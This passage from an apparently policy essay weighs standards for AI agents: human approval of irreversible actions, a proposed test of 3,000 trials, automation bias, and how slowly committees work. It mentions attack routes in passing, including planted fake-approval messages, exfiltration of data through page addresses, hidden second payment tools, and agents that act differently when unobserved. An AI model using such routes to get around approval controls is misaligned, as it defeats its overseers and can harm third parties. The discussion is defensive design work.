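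The six agencies tell organisations to prevent agents from carrying out "high impact actions" without prior human approval. Their examples are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. This is the most useful detail in any of the texts, because an agent that misjudges an action would probably also misjudge whether it needs approval.

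IMDA, Singapore's media and digital regulator, recommends approval at significant checkpoints such as "high-stakes or irreversible actions", and regular audits to check that human oversight still works. The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) wrote a separate addendum on agentic AI, and its draft told organisations to limit an agent's privileges "strictly only to what is necessary". The addendum extends a companion guide of measures that system owners may consider, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* explains, so the measures are voluntary. The agency's advice on OpenClaw asks for human approval of irreversible actions, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*.

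TC260's July guide calls for a security assessment before use and strict permission controls for as long as the agent runs, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026). The summary does not mention an approval step. Strict permissions can also prevent dangerous actions by blocking them, but an agent that is blocked from making payments can't pay bills.

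The European draft on oversight has to implement Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human approval in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait, at least two competent people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

None of this wording would let two laboratories agree on whether an agent complies. "High impact" and "high-stakes" leave the decision to the company, and "irreversible" sounds precise until someone asks whether a sent email counts. A committee could write this instead:

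1. To prevent losses that nobody can undo, an agent shall not carry out an irreversible action until a person has approved that particular action.
2. An action is irreversible if the operator could not restore every affected account, record and device to its previous state within 24 hours, without help from anyone outside the organisation.
3. Software that the agent cannot change shall enforce the approval. It shall show the approver the recipient, the amount and the full content, copied from the action itself and not from the agent's description of it.
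4. An independent laboratory shall run 3,000 trials, using a test set that the developer has not seen. The agent fails if it carries out a single irreversible action without approval.
5. The result lapses when the developer replaces the model or the operator adds a tool.

Under this definition, the false police tip is irreversible because Anthropic could not remove it from the police's system. Deleting a file is reversible if the company keeps a backup. Companies therefore have a reason to keep backups, because they would then need fewer approvals.

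The definition covers even a web search, which sends words to another company that may keep them. The committee would therefore have to exempt reading pages on an approved list of sites. It could not safely exempt all browsing, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can make it hide stolen data in the address of a page it requests.

#### Why 3,000 trials

The calculation for failure-free test hours on machinery works for trials too. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the highest rate that would still pass 5% of the time comes from

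(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001

A pass therefore gives 95% confidence that the agent fails less than about once in 1,000 trials. If each trial takes five minutes, the test needs 250 hours of agent time, or about five hours with 50 copies running at once, so it is practical to repeat for every new model.

To be confident of passing, the developer needs an agent much better than the limit. An agent that fails once in 10,000 trials still has about a 26% chance of failing the test. Repeated attempts make it easier for a weaker agent to pass by chance. An agent that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. So the committee should require the developer to explain each failure, and the laboratory to use a new test set for the next attempt.

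The test set also has to be varied. Running 30 situations 100 times each produces 3,000 trials but gives little evidence of how the agent behaves in other situations. The laboratory might divide the set equally between ordinary tasks, tasks in which the approver refuses or doesn't answer, and tasks containing a planted message claiming that someone has already approved the action. The 0.1% figure applies to that mixture and may not hold in a household or a hospital.

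Test awareness is less of a problem when testing a barrier outside the model than when testing the agent's character, because an agent that behaves well only during the test still meets the same barrier afterwards. The trials are mainly for finding routes around the barrier, such as a second payment tool that the engineers forgot. They could still miss a route that the agent tries only when it thinks nobody is watching.

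The clause does well on the first three of the five tests, because it names a hazard and states a condition that an outsider can check. It would also require more than current practice from anyone who now relies on a written instruction to the model. A buyer, an insurer or a regulator would still have to supply the consequences, but any of them could require a current certificate in a contract.

#### People who approve without reading

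Human approval gives no protection if the approver clicks "yes" automatically. IMDA says this tendency, called automation bias, has become a bigger concern as agents become more capable. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that IMDA also warns of alert fatigue and suggests tracking how often people override the agent.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it proceed without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in. That may be a reasonable choice for writing software, because people can usually undo the agent's changes.

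Override rates don't show whether people are paying attention, since a low rate could mean that the agent makes good requests or that nobody reads them. Airports have a better test, in which software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures and records whether security staff notice them. A company could similarly put bad requests, such as a payment to an unknown account, into the approval queue and count how many the reviewers reject. A committee could add a minimum rejection rate to the clause, but it doesn't yet have the data to choose one.

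The number of approval requests also matters, because an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. The Financial Stability Board expects real-time human monitoring to become less practical as companies use more agents, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The board favours people setting limits on what an agent may do instead of approving each decision. The rewritten clause is a compromise because it keeps individual approval for actions that can't be undone.

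It also misses harm that builds up from reversible steps, and harm that the approver wants. A fraudster would approve every payment the agent makes to the fraudster's account.

### How long each route takes

Committees work much more slowly than AI companies. The last column of this table uses the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra as the interval between models, though other companies may release models less often.

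| Document | Start | Published | Elapsed time | Model releases at one every 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese practice guide on agents | Draft, 31 March 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 3 months | 1 or 2 |
| Singapore's addendum on agentic AI | Draft, 22 October 2025 | June 2026 | 8 months | About 4 |
| Chinese national standard on generative AI, GB/T 45654 | First technical document, October 2023 | 25 April 2025 | 18 months | About 10 |
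| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Request for information, July 2021 | January 2023 | 18 months | About 10 |
| European standard on quality management, EN 18286 | Commission's request, May 2023 | July 2026 | 38 months | About 20 |
| Typical ISO standard | First proposal | | About 3 years, by ISO's own estimate | About 20 |

The times for the Chinese guide and Singapore's addendum leave out the work before the first public draft, while the European time includes several months before lawmakers agreed on the AI Act. But the differences between the times are too large for the different starting points to explain.

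Committees spend much of the time hearing objections. TC260 gave the public 15 days to comment on its draft guide. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency allowed ten weeks for its addendum, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025). A large developer can ask its lawyers for a response within 15 days, but a hospital that wants to try the draft rules on its own systems, or a foreign company that has to translate them first, will struggle to finish.

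A short comment period does little damage if the document is only advice, because people can ignore a bad recommendation and TC260 can correct it. But a regulator may later make the advice a condition of doing business, as the CAC did with the technical document on generative AI. A flaw that seemed unimportant during the comment period could then prevent a company from launching its product. The CAC could avoid this by holding a longer consultation before it attaches legal consequences to a guide.

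Writing a standard quickly also limits the evidence its drafters can use. TC260 published its guide shortly before the Hugging Face break-in, so its drafters could not learn from the year's most informative incident. But slow committees use old evidence too. The European drafts that Nannini and colleagues analysed date from January 2026, also before the break-in, and changing them takes far more procedure than changing the TC260 guide.

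A committee loses little by quickly writing rules for controls that laboratories can already check. It can test a draft rule on logs or stop times in a few weeks, and the rule will probably still make sense ten models later. More meetings would not do much to improve rules that limit an agent's behaviour unless researchers find a better way to measure it.

Committees can also separate the parts of a standard that go out of date quickly from those that last. The American standard for cryptographic products, FIPS 140-3, sets the general requirements, while NIST lists the approved methods in separate documents that it can update without revising the standard. A standard for agents could similarly fix the approval rule and the number of trials, and let a group of laboratories replace the attacks every three months. The group would need rules on who may join, because whoever picks the attacks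 largely decides which products pass.

### Is a low common floor worth having?

Critics of consensus say it produces a text weak enough for the most reluctant member to accept. Suppose five developers are setting a limit on how often prompt injection attacks may succeed against an agent. Attacks on their own agents succeed 0.2%, 1%, 3%, 8% and 20% of the time, and no developer will vote for a limit that its own agent fails. If everyone has to agree, the limit is 20% and no developer has to improve its agent. If two thirds of the votes are enough, four developers can agree on 8%, and only the developer at 20% has to improve.

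The November pact among 20 Chinese organisations fits this description, since its security measure adds little to what Tencent was already doing. The early version of Responsible Care in the chemical industry also fits.

The example leaves out the developer with the best agent. That developer has a reason to push for a strict limit, because a 1% limit would cost it nothing and would force three competitors to spend money or leave the market. Such pressure can make a standard stronger, but it can also be a form of capture if the limit happens to suit one company's method.

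Even a modest standard would be useful, because much of the danger comes from people who would not meet it. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that AI developers lack strong enough incentives to use them. A rule requiring a login would be very basic for a large AI company, but all 119 of the MCP servers that Knostic checked by hand in 2025 would have failed it.

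Modest minimum requirements could also be easy to agree on. Bengio and colleagues found that companies in the United States and China had independently reached similar conclusions about limiting agents' access. OpenAI runs its programming agent in an isolated environment with network access off by default, DeepSeek also isolates its agents, and Huawei's cloud business warns customers about running OpenClaw directly on their own machines. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the report, including staff of several competing AI developers. They called the result a shared baseline but admitted that there was much less agreement on systems of many agents.

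Committees do sometimes tighten a minimum requirement. The payment card industry's security standard used to require more than a password only for administrators and people connecting from outside. Since March 2025 it has required this for everyone who enters the part of a network that holds card data. The card companies that control the standard have a strong interest in preventing fraud, and they can require shops to comply. No comparable group bears the loss when an agent harms a stranger, so a standard for agents would be more likely to stay at its original level.

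A minimum standard can also discourage companies from doing more than it requires. A company that meets a weak standard can advertise the certificate and show it to a judge, and its managers will find it harder to justify spending more. This risk is greatest when the test measures little. A certificate for "aligned behaviour" would reassure customers about something nobody can measure yet, whereas one for tamper-proof logs covers a specific property.

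ISO normally reviews a standard within five years of publishing it, and OpenAI would release more than 30 models in five years at its 2026 pace. The drafters could instead schedule stricter limits in the first edition, such as a maximum attack success rate of 8% in the first year, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. A company whose agent now fails against 8% of attacks might accept that more readily than an immediate limit of 1%, because the company would have two years to improve.
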